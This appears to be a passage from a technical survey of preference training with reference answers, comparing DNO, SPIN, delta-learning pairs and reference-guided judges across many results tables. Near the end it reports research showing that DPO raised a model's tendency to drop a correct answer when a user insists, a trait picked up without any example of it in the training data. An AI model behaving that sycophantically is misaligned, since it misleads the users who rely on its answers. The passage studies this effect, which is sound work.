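By the third round, the policy's answer won 82% of the pairs that included a reference answer, but the looser margin for the policy's wins inflates this figure. The average number of the policy's five answers that beat the reference is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.49 to 1.22 and then 1.90. On these answers, SPIN's rule would have reversed the judge's preference in about 10%, 24% and 38% of cases, not counting ties. A policy trained with SPIN's rule might improve more slowly, in which case its share of wrong labels would also grow more slowly.

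The 82% also shows that authorship still predicted the label in the third round, but in the opposite direction. A policy could lower the loss by moving away from whatever makes an answer look like GPT-4-Turbo's. He and colleagues found that a policy learned less when its own answers always won, so this cue may also do some harm. Pairs made only of the policy's answers don't have this problem, but their share of the new pairs fell from more than half in the second round to a fifth in the third.

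### How much the comparison helps

To find out what the judge contributes, Rosset and colleagues also trained Orca-2.5 in two simpler ways. One was their version of SPIN, in which GPT-4-Turbo's answer always wins. In the other, DNO-Restrictive, the judge scored every answer, but they kept only the pairs in which the reference won. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 prompts. The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

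| | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Characters per answer | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 | 6.88 | 63.5% |
| Reference always wins | 16.1% | 16.2% | 1,922 | 7.55 | 44.8% |
| Only pairs the reference won | 19.2% | 21.6% | 1,795 | 7.46 | – |
| Full DNO | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 | 7.48 | 54.2% |

Dropping the pairs that the judge disputed raised the length-adjusted win rate by 5.4 points. Letting the policy's answers win added only 1.0 more, compared with 5.8 before the adjustment, so much of the unadjusted gain probably came from longer answers. Rosset and colleagues call it imperative to let the policy learn from comparisons it wins, but their length-adjusted results support the weaker conclusion that a developer should stop training on reference answers that lose. The three methods scored about the same on MT-Bench. All three lowered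 GSM8K scores, but assuming that the reference wins lowered them twice as much as the other two methods did.

Fresh answers also mattered. When the team trained the initial model in one pass on the mixed pairs from all three rounds, the win rate was only about 18%.

A longer run used ten times as many prompts. Over its six rounds, the length-adjusted win rate went from 10.8% before training to 9.0%, 14.6%, 21.8%, 22.9%, 32.1% and 33.1%. The MT-Bench score meanwhile rose from 6.88 to a peak of 7.42, then fell to 6.97. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the reference answers and scored the training data, and the benchmark measures wins against its answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write answers that GPT-4-Turbo rates highly.

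Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the method from its description and repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, scored the pools, judged the benchmark and served as the opponent:

| | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
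| Reference always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the reference won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No reference answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |

The order by length-adjusted win rate is the same as before. This time, full DNO has no advantage without the adjustment, and its answers are so long that the adjustment may be unreliable. Tsai and colleagues trained each version once. Another run of full DNO, with a different configuration, had a win rate of 48.3% instead of 41.8%, a gap as large as most of those in the table. Together, the two studies make it likely that always choosing the reference makes the trained model worse, but they don't establish by how much.

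The row without reference answers shows that they still helped. In the first round, GPT-4o gave the references an average of 4.86 and Llama's answers 3.28, so the references gave the policy better examples than most of its own answers. By the third round, Llama's average was 0.26 points above the references'. Mistral-7B, a weaker model that Tsai and colleagues trained in the same way, was still half a point below them, and the references won 71% of the new pairs that included one. With a judge, the same procedure could treat the two models differently, whereas always preferring the reference would have suited Mistral much better than Llama.

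### Original text, rewrites and continuations

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) apply the same idea to pretraining, where the reference answer is the text that comes next in a document. Their method, self-improving pretraining, splits a document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens, then collects up to three kinds of candidate for those tokens: the original text, a stronger model's rewrite of it, and up to 16 continuations by the policy. A judge compares every pair of candidates for quality, and each candidate's score is its share of wins. When the aim is a safer model, the judge also checks each candidate for safety. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the best candidate over the worst.

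At first, the judge mostly chose the original text or the rewrite. The policy's share of the wins grew during training, both for a model trained from scratch and for one that was already pretrained. This share also depends on how many continuations the judge compares. If 16 continuations and one original were all equally good, a continuation would come first 94% of the time. So a growing share is a sign of progress, but even a large majority wouldn't show that the policy's typical continuation had matched the original.

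The most useful experiment keeps the candidates the same and changes only who decides. Tan and colleagues took a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on web text selected to include unsafe content. Quality is the share of comparisons won against the untrained model's continuations, and safety is an average over five tests:

| | Quality after ordinary text | Quality after unsafe text | Safety |
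|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| SFT on the rewrite | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Rewrite always beats one continuation | 53.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Judge compares rewrite with one continuation | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| Judge ranks 16 continuations | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| Judge ranks original and 16 continuations | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| Judge ranks original, rewrite and 16 continuations | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

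With one rewrite and one continuation, letting the judge pick the winner instead of assuming the rewrite won raised all three scores by 4 to 7 points. This is cleaner evidence than the DNO comparisons, because the number of candidates didn't change and different models judged the training pairs and graded the tests. DPO with the rewrite as the assumed winner also barely changed safety, although SFT on the same rewrites improved it by nearly 10 points. The model could evidently learn safety from the rewrites, but it didn't when DPO assumed they won. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-4-turbo's answers.

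More of the improvement came from comparing the policy's own continuations with one another. Comparing sixteen of them without any reference text gave scores of 71.1 on ordinary text and 88.9 on safety. Adding the original text raised both scores by about 2 points, and also adding the rewrite brought no further gain. However, continuations of unsafe text were lower in quality with these larger pools than with a single judged pair.

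The reference worked badly as the only standard of comparison. When the judge compared each of the 16 continuations with the reference instead of with each other, quality after ordinary text dropped from 73.6 to 59.6. One likely reason is that two continuations that both beat the reference then look equally good.

### Close answers and familiar style

Judges make most of their mistakes when two answers are close in quality, which becomes the usual case as the policy catches up with the reference. Tan and colleagues trained their quality judge on pairs of passages, assuming that each original was better than a version another model had deliberately spoiled. The judge learned to pick the original more than 90% of the time, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on two good continuations.

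DNO's margin rule leaves out the pairs with the closest scores. In a separate test with ordinary DPO, Rosset and colleagues got a win rate of 11.6% from 42,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, compared with 9.6% from all 63,000. Tsai and colleagues tried minimum margins from 1 to 5 points and found no clear trend. The rule accepts the policy's win over a reference on a difference of one point, so the pairs that correct the assumption that the reference is better have the weakest evidence behind them. Tsai and colleagues loosened the margin to make up for GPT-4o's tendency to rate its own answers highly, but they note that they can't tell from the scores whether a given gap comes from bias or from quality.

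If the judge comes from the same model family as the reference's author, its verdicts again reflect the author's taste. Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of how much judges favour models trained on related data. The average score was about 24% when the judge had written the training data, and 3% to 9% when another model from its family had. In one of their own runs, they replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge during training, and the gain in length-adjusted win rate shrank from 13.6 points to 8.4. Either GPT-4o gave better ratings, or its ratings trained the policy to write in a way that GPT-4o later rewarded in the test.

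Scores from a shared pool are also relative. GPT-4-Turbo's average rating of the reference answers fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over DNO's three rounds, although GPT-4-Turbo had written them all in advance. Better answers from the policy could explain the drop, and so could harder prompts, since each round used new ones. Either way, fewer reference answers reach the 5 points a chosen answer needs, even if they are as good as before.

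Tsai and colleagues always placed the reference answer last in the list, so any bias the judge had for or against the last answer affected the reference every time. Argilla avoids this by randomizing the order, which requires no extra calls. Judging is also expensive. For about 64,000 prompts, Tsai and colleagues needed roughly 128,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write the reference answers and half to score the pools. If they had assumed that the reference won, they would have needed only the first half.

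## Training on preferred answers weaker than the model

A judge can stop the reference answer from being labeled as preferred once the policy's answers are better. A developer can also have a small, weak model write the rejected answer, so that the reference answer is usually the better of the two, however good the policy becomes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a policy can improve by training on such pairs even when its own answers are better than both.

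They hypothesize that preference training on some natural preference pairs takes the policy beyond the quality of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the policy can already write, so SFT on it hurts or at best doesn't help. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers.

### Weak answers over weaker ones

For a first test, Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback pairs and removed every answer by a model that people rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on what was left. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

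| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models imitate answers worse than their own, and the larger model lost almost 8 points. DPO on the same chosen answers produced small gains.

A second experiment replaced quality with the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

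### Who writes the rejected answer

These results seem to conflict with SPIN, where the dataset's quality limits the policy's. The difference is in the rejected answer. If the policy's answers have a quality of 7, the reference answers 6 and a small model's answers 3, SPIN trains the policy to prefer the 6 to its own 7, which makes it worse. Training it to prefer the 6 to the 3 can make it better, because the policy wrote neither answer and the pair reinforces whatever makes a 6 better than a 3.

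The DPO formulas make this precise. Write p_C for the distribution of the model that writes the chosen answers and p_R for that of the model that writes the rejected ones. The reward that best explains the labels is log( p_C / p_R ), as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out. Perfect DPO training would therefore give

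π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

The numbers 7, 6 and 3 can also be read as a 70% chance of a correct answer for the policy, 60% for the reference model and 30% for the small model. This example treats all correct answers as one answer and all wrong ones as another, with β = 1. The reference model gives correct answers twice as often as the small model and wrong answers 0.57 times as often. Training therefore multiplies the policy's odds of being correct by 2/0.57, or about 3.5, which raises its chance of a correct answer from 70% to 89%. If the policy writes the rejected answers itself, p_R equals π₀, the two cancel, and the policy ends at the reference model's 60%.

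Geng and colleagues tested both arrangements by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer 50,000 prompts. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers, which is SPIN's rule with a weak reference, lowered the score to 63.2. These changes are small but in the expected directions. A safety experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with them. Replacing a dataset's rejected answers with the policy's own, while keeping its chosen answers, doubled compliance with harmful requests.

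The formula also explains the 81 headings. It has no term for the level of the chosen answer, so training doesn't stop when the policy reaches three headings, or 60% correct. The policy can therefore surpass the reference answers, but it can also exaggerate a difference between the two writers.

### Matching a judged dataset

The largest test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had been through SFT only. Its developers had built their preference data by collecting answers to 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72 billion parameters and having GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took each chosen answer from one small model and each rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without any ratings. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

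| Training pairs | Chosen writer's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. This isn't a clear example of learning from weaker answers, because Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the policy on average and scores about twice as high on MATH, a set of competition math problems (63.1 against 31.2).

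The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models are a stricter test. The model that wrote the chosen answers was worse than the policy on nine of the 11 benchmarks, and the policy still improved on eight of those nine, by 0.3 to 5.3 points. On GSM8K, for example, that model scored 66.2 and the policy rose from 76.0 to 79.8. About two fifths of the total gain came from MATH, where this model too was better than the policy. So the hypothesis holds for answers that really are weaker, but the gains there are smaller than the headline result suggests.

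Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same contrast between DPO and SFT in Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. They paired answers to mathematics problems, preferring those from the 7-billion-parameter s1 model to those from its 3-billion-parameter version. SFT on the preferred answers made the model worse. DPO on the pairs helped about as much as DPO on much stronger, correctness-checked answers from DeepSeek-R1.

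A control in the same paper complicates the explanation. One model wrote both answers in each pair, and Lee and colleagues varied which of them were correct. The policy's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct answers were preferred over incorrect ones, but it also rose when the preference was reversed. Scores across the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers differed by only 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. But the gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the improvement comes from this kind of training regardless of which answer is preferred.

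### A proof for logistic regression

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner. Each input is a random list of d numbers, and its correct label, 0 or 1, depends on which side of a plane it falls on. A model is a direction in the same space. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, which is perpendicular to the plane, and α is the cosine of that angle.

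The student's direction has cosine α₀ with the true direction. A better teacher (cosine α_c) and a worse one (cosine α_r) label each input, and training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's less likely. These effects cancel where the teachers agree. On average, each step moves the student towards the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. This difference points partly towards the true direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

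It also contains the teachers' errors. Define a model's error as the part of its direction that is at right angles to the true one, and let s be the overlap (the inner product) between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is large when the better teacher makes the same mistakes as the student. The theorem also requires enough dimensions, large batches, a small learning rate and a suitable stopping point.

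If the teachers' errors point in random directions, s is close to zero when the number of dimensions, d, is large. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would help once d exceeds 2,000. By the same formula, a student with 95% accuracy would need about 480,000 dimensions.

The improvement in that example is tiny. If the three models' errors don't overlap, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%, then falls towards 57%, below both teachers, if training never stops. Under the same assumption, training on the 70% teacher's labels alone and stopping at the right moment would take the student to 81.8%. So the theorem shows that a pair of weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but it doesn't explain why DPO helps language models where SFT hurts. Shared errors may be part of the reason. Two models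 from the same family probably make many of the same mistakes, and subtracting one model from the other removes those mistakes, whereas SFT on either would pass them on.

### When a wider gap stops helping

To see how large the gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The policy's score rose as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they were as good as the policy's own. SFT results, by contrast, kept improving as the model that wrote the answers got stronger, but SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers still helped less than DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones.

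Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop in likelihood does the most harm when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. On the earlier scale, an example would be training a policy at 6 to prefer a 9 over an 8.

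The gap between the chosen and rejected writers can also be in something the policy already does well. When Lee and colleagues kept the rejected writer fixed and used increasingly strong chosen writers, scores on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, barely changed, while scores on science and programming kept rising. They suggest that the policy was already too good at mathematics to gain much. Under the formula, too, a policy that is correct 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, even if the chosen writer is far more accurate than the rejected one. Differences in style between the writers still have their full effect, so style makes up a growing share of what the policy learns.

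### Large over small in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Two open model families adopted the recipe with a very wide gap, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its models, gives these averages for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten benchmarks:

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, writer of the chosen answers | 83.2 |
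| Qwen3-0.6B, writer of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Policy before DPO | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The writer of the chosen answers was much better than the policy here, so this isn't a test of learning from weaker answers. The developers suggest that SFT failed because the answers were weaker than the data the policy had already learned from. Whatever the reason, the chosen answers were again useful when paired with rejected ones. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning, when the model scored 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it, in a single run of each.

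Not every skill improved. The policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2, even though Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher on it than Qwen3-0.6B. So even when one of the two models that wrote the answers is much better at a skill, the policy may not improve at it.

For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers compared these pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first attempt at judged data did no better than an older dataset (55.4 against 55.5), probably because nearly all the answers in the pool were good. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the result to 57.4. Large-over-small pairs without a judge gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4. The unjudged pairs were as useful as the judged ones, but the policy evidently learned different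 things from each kind.

Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose until the training set reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on competition mathematics were still rising with that many pairs. The developers therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without explicit reasoning. Hugging Face trained it with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO. For the reasoning mode, the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. For the other mode, the pairs came from the Tülu 3 preference data. Hugging Face reports improvements in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas, but doesn't discuss saturation. It also gives no scores for this step alone, so SmolLM3 is evidence that the recipe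 is practical, but not of how much it helps. The model got worse at handling long texts, which Hugging Face attributes mainly to an earlier training stage and partly to the lack of preference pairs longer than 24,000 tokens.

### Wrong labels and writing habits

A larger model doesn't always write the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels in Geng and colleagues' best dataset, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's gave almost the same result (62.9, against 63.4 with the original labels).

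In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with known correct answers. In about four fifths of their pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. Where only one was right, the larger model had written it in about 66% of mathematics pairs and 84% to 89% of pairs from a search task. With two labels in three correct, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, which leaves a weak signal in the right direction. Training on mathematics pairs still raised Qwen3-8B's average on four benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on which model family wrote the answers. But training on answers from two ZeroSearch search models lowered its score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect this happened because the larger and smaller ZeroSearch models had learned from tasks of different difficulty, so they differed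 in more than skill.

Using the same two writers throughout also lets the policy predict the label from style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how well a single feature predicts it. If the chosen writer uses bold text in 70% of its answers and the rejected writer in 20%, guessing from bold text alone gives the right label 75% of the time (one half plus half the difference between the two rates). More data doesn't change this accuracy. If a policy uses bold text in half its answers, perfect DPO with β = 1 would raise its use of bold text from 50% to 90% of answers.

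Length is the most obvious such feature. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs. The Olmo 3 developers found the same bias and, for chat prompts, kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

Curci and colleagues got much worse results from two writers than Geng and colleagues did. They compared training OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, with training it on datasets that used the same prompts but only two writers and no judge. The original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the two-writer datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues had found no such gap with the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, where training on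 their pairs gave 55.0 and training on the judged data gave 54.8. The two teams used different writers and different policies, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

Style is probably only part of the explanation. Curci and colleagues also tested nine writers without a judge, ranking them by benchmark score, so the same writer's answers could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. This improved on the two-writer average by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of the four policies they tried, but the results remained well below those from the judged data.

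The two writers can also differ in a trait that nobody intended to teach. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists that it is wrong. Qwen3-32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the pairs that prefer the large model's answer to the small model's gave 35%, and reversing those pairs gave 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase, which is consistent with the policy learning the difference between the writers and not just the habits of one.

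Blank and colleagues found no example of this behaviour in the training data, and only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates of the behaviour accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, so a developer who wants to avoid such a trait may have to choose different writers instead of filtering their answers.

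## Showing the reference to a judge instead of placing it in the pair

When two models write the two sides of a pair, the policy can lower its loss by learning to tell the writers apart. A developer can avoid this by having the policy write both answers and showing the reference answer only to a judge, which uses it to choose between the two. The DPO loss then never includes the reference's wording. In DNO, by contrast, the reference is a candidate alongside the policy's answers and can become the chosen one.

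Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference-guided judging on its own and then for training. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, but it can't check a response to a request for advice or a cover letter that way. They wanted to know whether a language model given a good reference answer could judge responses to such requests.

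### Two prompts for the judge

Both of their prompts give the judge an instruction, a reference answer and two candidates.

In RefEval, the judge decides which candidate follows the instruction better. The judge should check facts against the reference, identify what makes the reference successful, and consider how closely each candidate matches it.

With RefMatch, the judge should pick the candidate that "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". It should first decide which aspects of the reference matter for the instruction, and it shouldn't count shared words or formatting if the candidate doesn't follow the instruction. Both prompts discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

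Suppose the policy answers the question about Southampton twice, naming cars once and buses once. Cars is probably correct, but the reference names buses, so the answer naming buses should win under either prompt. Both answers are the policy's own, but the reference still determines which one it learns to prefer.

### Weak judges gain most

Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already picked the better answer. GPT-4o wrote the references. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each judged every pair in both orders.

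The judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time with RefEval and 77.7% with RefMatch, compared with 73.7% for a prompt much like RefEval but without the reference. Two earlier prompts that also included the reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, about 2 points more than their versions without it. A reference evidently helps much more when the prompt explains how to use it.

The average hides large differences between judges:

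| Judge | Without a reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o, with its own answers as references | 86.8% | 87.6% |

The weak judges gained 8 to 10 points, while the strongest gained about 1 point or less. We would expect this if the reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks, since GPT-4o's own answer contains little that GPT-4o couldn't have worked out anyway. RefMatch even lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, to 84.6%. Matching a reference seems to be a good substitute for a judge's own judgment only when that judgment is poor.

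Better references can still help a strong judge. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the hardest of the five datasets, an expert who hadn't seen the candidates corrected GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But Shi and colleagues had picked those 23 pairs because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so any change in its verdicts there could only raise its score. Three other judges gained about as much, which is better evidence because the pairs weren't chosen based on those judges' mistakes.

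### Training on the judge's choices

The training recipe uses the policy as its own judge:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes reference answers to 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, at a cost of about $40.
2. The policy goes through SFT on these answers.
3. The policy then writes five answers to each prompt.
4. A copy of the same model compares all ten possible pairs of those five, with the reference in view, and each answer's score is its average result.
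5. DPO trains the policy to prefer the best of the five to the worst.

The table below shows length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval and results on Arena-Hard, which is similar but uses difficult prompts from real users. Except in the first two rows and the last, every model went through SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers and then DPO, and these rows differ only in what ranked the five answers. ROUGE measures shared words, BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data.

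| | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT alone | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore with the reference | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
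| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 itself | 84.8 | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 |

RefEval used no preference labels but did about as well as ArmoRM. This result is useful to a developer who has good answers but no such labels.

Most of the gain came without showing the judge the reference, though. On AlpacaEval, DPO with RefEval added 19.2 points to Llama's score after SFT, while DPO with the reference-free judge added 13.6. That judge had already trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers in step 2, so the remaining 5.6 points measure only the benefit of seeing the reference again while judging. On Arena-Hard, Qwen's extra 2.3 points are within the margin of error.

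ROUGE and BERTScore rank the same kind of candidates by closeness to the same references, but on AlpacaEval the models trained with these metrics scored well below the ones trained with a judge that saw no reference. Closeness to DeepSeek-V3's text is therefore a poor way to rank candidates by itself, and RefEval's advantage must come largely from the judge's own assessment.

Shi and colleagues also divided the test prompts by type. The reference helped both models substantially with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder in open-ended tasks and needs a model with more post-training, which Llama had.

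To see how much depends on the references, they repeated the Llama experiment with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model:

| Source of references | Benchmark | SFT alone | Judge without a reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval | 28.7 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard | 42.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard | 40.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 |

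Shi and colleagues conclude that reference-guided judging helps even with weaker references, which is true in both comparisons. But the sizes of the effects are odd, because switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered the final model's score by 29 points on AlpacaEval and hardly at all on Arena-Hard. The 16.6-point advantage on Arena-Hard may be partly due to an unusually poor reference-free run, which gained only 1 point over SFT. On AlpacaEval, the 44.4 is also below the 49.2 that Llama reached through DPO with ArmoRM and no references. The ablation changes the SFT data and the judge's references together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner ablation would keep DeepSeek-V3's answers for SFT and change only the references shown to the judge.

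### Word overlap as a reward

ROUGE's weak results seem to contradict Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who found that an even cruder use of the reference can match a reward model. They trained policies by GRPO, with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is an old measure of translation quality:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference. B is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the answer's length.

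Word sequences shared with a reference can reflect an answer's content as well as its style. One prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference has a heading for each language and gives 6.1 billion. An answer with both headings and the figure 6.1 scored 0.18, while an answer with a wrong figure scored 0.10. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU, which measures this overlap, agreed with users' choices 74.2% of the time when given five references. The agreement rate was 76% to 78% for two reward models and 65% for always choosing the longer answer.

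These are average scores on four benchmarks after training on 5,000 prompts:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three policies. But SFT on the same references, run for the same number of steps, did at least as well as BLEU on all three, tying on Llama. Chang and colleagues rightly warn that no comparison between SFT and GRPO is entirely fair. Still, the results give little reason to think that rewarding overlap teaches a policy more than imitation does, which fits ROUGE's poor results in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

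BLEU also works poorly as a reward when the reference is the wrong length. In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-7B, references from Gemini-2.5-Pro gave an average of 34.6, hardly better than no training, while references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 41.9. On the chatbot prompts, Gemini's answers averaged 4.5 times the length of the answers being scored. At that ratio, the brevity penalty B is exp(−3.5), or 0.03, and an answer that is one eighth longer scores 65% higher if its words match the reference equally well. The reward then mostly measures length. A judge that compares content shouldn't have this particular weakness.

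### Style within one model's answers

Both answers in the pair come from the policy, so authorship can't predict the label. A judge's bias toward its own text can't affect the comparison either, since all five candidates come from the same model.

But one model's answers still vary in style, and the judge may favour those that read like the reference. Shi and colleagues describe RefMatch as a "semantic and stylistic matcher". Its warning against surface similarity covers only candidates that fail the instruction, so the judge can still use formatting to choose between two that follow it. The same could happen with RefEval, which has the judge consider how closely a candidate matches the reference.

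Taking the best and worst of five answers magnifies any such preference. Suppose half of the policy's answers end with a summary, as the reference does, and the judge scores only on that. The chosen answer then has a summary 97% of the time, because it lacks one only when all five do, and the rejected answer has one only when all five do, or 3% of the time. The policy could predict the label from the summary almost as well as it could from authorship in SPIN. Real judges consider much more than this, so the true effect must be smaller, but removing the reference from the pair doesn't eliminate it.

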